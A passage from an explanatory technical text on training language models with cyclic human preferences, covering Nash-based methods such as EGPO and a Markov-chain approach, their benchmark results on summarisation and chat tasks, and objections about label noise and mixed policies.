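On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, it scored 57.6% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 71.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one, 1.2 and 0.9 points above the best alternatives. Small design choices had effects of a similar size. For example, removing the limit on embedding length raised the score of one 8-billion-parameter version from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the main result.

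The two terms cleanly separate the ranking from the cycles only if the embeddings average to zero. In one trained model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic term then gives some summaries an advantage over the average opponent, and that advantage is part of a ranking. The size of the cyclic term therefore can't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

The researchers also changed the weights of the two terms during training. In the first round, the ranking term had double weight and the cyclic term had none. By the third round, for which they report their main comparison, the cyclic term had only 42% of its full weight and the ranking term had 158%. This schedule raised the length-corrected win rate of one chat model by 1.75 points, so the improvement came from training that gave cycles less influence than the preference model did.

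### Extragradient and Markov chain methods

Extragradient methods reduce circling by taking a trial step before each real one. The trial step uses win rates against the summariser's current policy. The real step starts from the same point but uses win rates against the trial policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove that each real step shrinks the bound on the distance from the penalised solution by a constant factor. Random errors in the estimated win rates leave some remaining distance but do not slow this progress.

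The factor depends on the number of possible responses. With three summaries and a penalty of 0.1, the largest step size in the theorem reduces the bound by 1.4% per step, so halving it takes about 49 steps. Real summaries have far too many possible wordings for this guarantee to be useful, although the method may still work well.

In tests on chat prompts about safety, EGPO beat the starting model up to 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD. It also beat Nash-MD directly in 53–56% of comparisons. A fine-tuned language model supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation, so the results measure how well EGPO optimised for that model's preferences. Each full EGPO update requires two gradient steps.

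Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive because another method, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD directly. These results are inconsistent with giving each policy a single score, but they don't form a cycle, because MPO beat both other models. The TL;DR results have the same pattern. The reward-trained summariser beat the starting model 99.0% of the time and the best Nash-MD version did so 98.2% of the time, but the Nash-MD version beat the reward-trained summariser directly.

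The method of Koriyama and Liang has no opponent. It starts with one summary and repeatedly replaces it with another, choosing summaries that people prefer to the current one more often. The chance of moving from x to y is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U measures how strongly people prefer y to x. These moves form a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The trained policy is the share of time the chain spends on each summary in the long run.

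If U is the log-odds and the starting model gives the three summaries in the worked example equal probability, the results are close to those of the other methods:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training, β = 1 | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Nash policy for log-odds, τ = 1 | 44% | 16% | 40% |

All three put A first. Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and the Nash policy are nearly the same when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. The first step of either method then gives almost the same policy as training on average preferences, and the second step includes most of the effect of the cycle. If human preferences are mostly transitive, a developer may therefore gain little from choosing one of these methods over another.

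### Objections to training on cycles

When three labels form a cycle, a reward model can only fit a compromise between them. A general preference model can fit all three, so it can learn a cycle that exists only because a label is wrong.

More labels per pair would help a model tell errors from real preferences, because random errors don't reverse majorities. Random errors therefore can't create a cycle in the underlying probabilities, although they can leave a small cyclic part. For three summaries with scores spaced 0.8 apart, randomly flipping 17% of labels makes the log-odds around the triangle add up to 0.08 instead of zero. Most pairs in the TL;DR data have only one label, so the model must rely on similar comparisons elsewhere to identify errors. It will still learn any mistakes that annotators share.

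Another concern is that a mixed policy gives different readers different summaries of the same post. In the worked example, one reader in six would get B, although 90% of annotators prefer A to B. A developer could always show the most probable summary, C, but would then lose the Nash policy's guarantee, because 60% of annotators prefer B to C. Language models usually produce varied outputs anyway, and the Nash policy requires a mixture only when every summary loses a majority vote to some other summary.

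Munos and colleagues see the mixture as an advantage when readers disagree. They describe three groups of readers, each with one strong preference and otherwise indifferent. If 32% of readers prefer Y to X, 34% prefer X to Z and 34% prefer Z to Y, the Nash policy chooses X and Y 34% of the time each and Z 32% of the time. Reward-based training without a penalty would always choose X. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, it would always choose Y instead, while the Nash policy would barely change.

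But neither policy depends on which group a reader belongs to, because pooled win rates don't record who prefers what. If one reader cares only about coverage, another only about accuracy and a third only about brevity, as in the earlier example, the Nash policy gives each reader their favourite summary a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. A summariser conditioned on each reader's priority could always produce that reader's favourite.

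Pooled cycles of this kind are therefore a reason to record who made each choice, although personalisation brought little benefit for the TL;DR annotators Dong and colleagues studied. A personalised summariser would not resolve a cycle within one person's preferences. The reader prefers another summary to each one in the cycle, so a policy that always picks the same summary always loses to the same alternative. A mixed policy at least avoids this.
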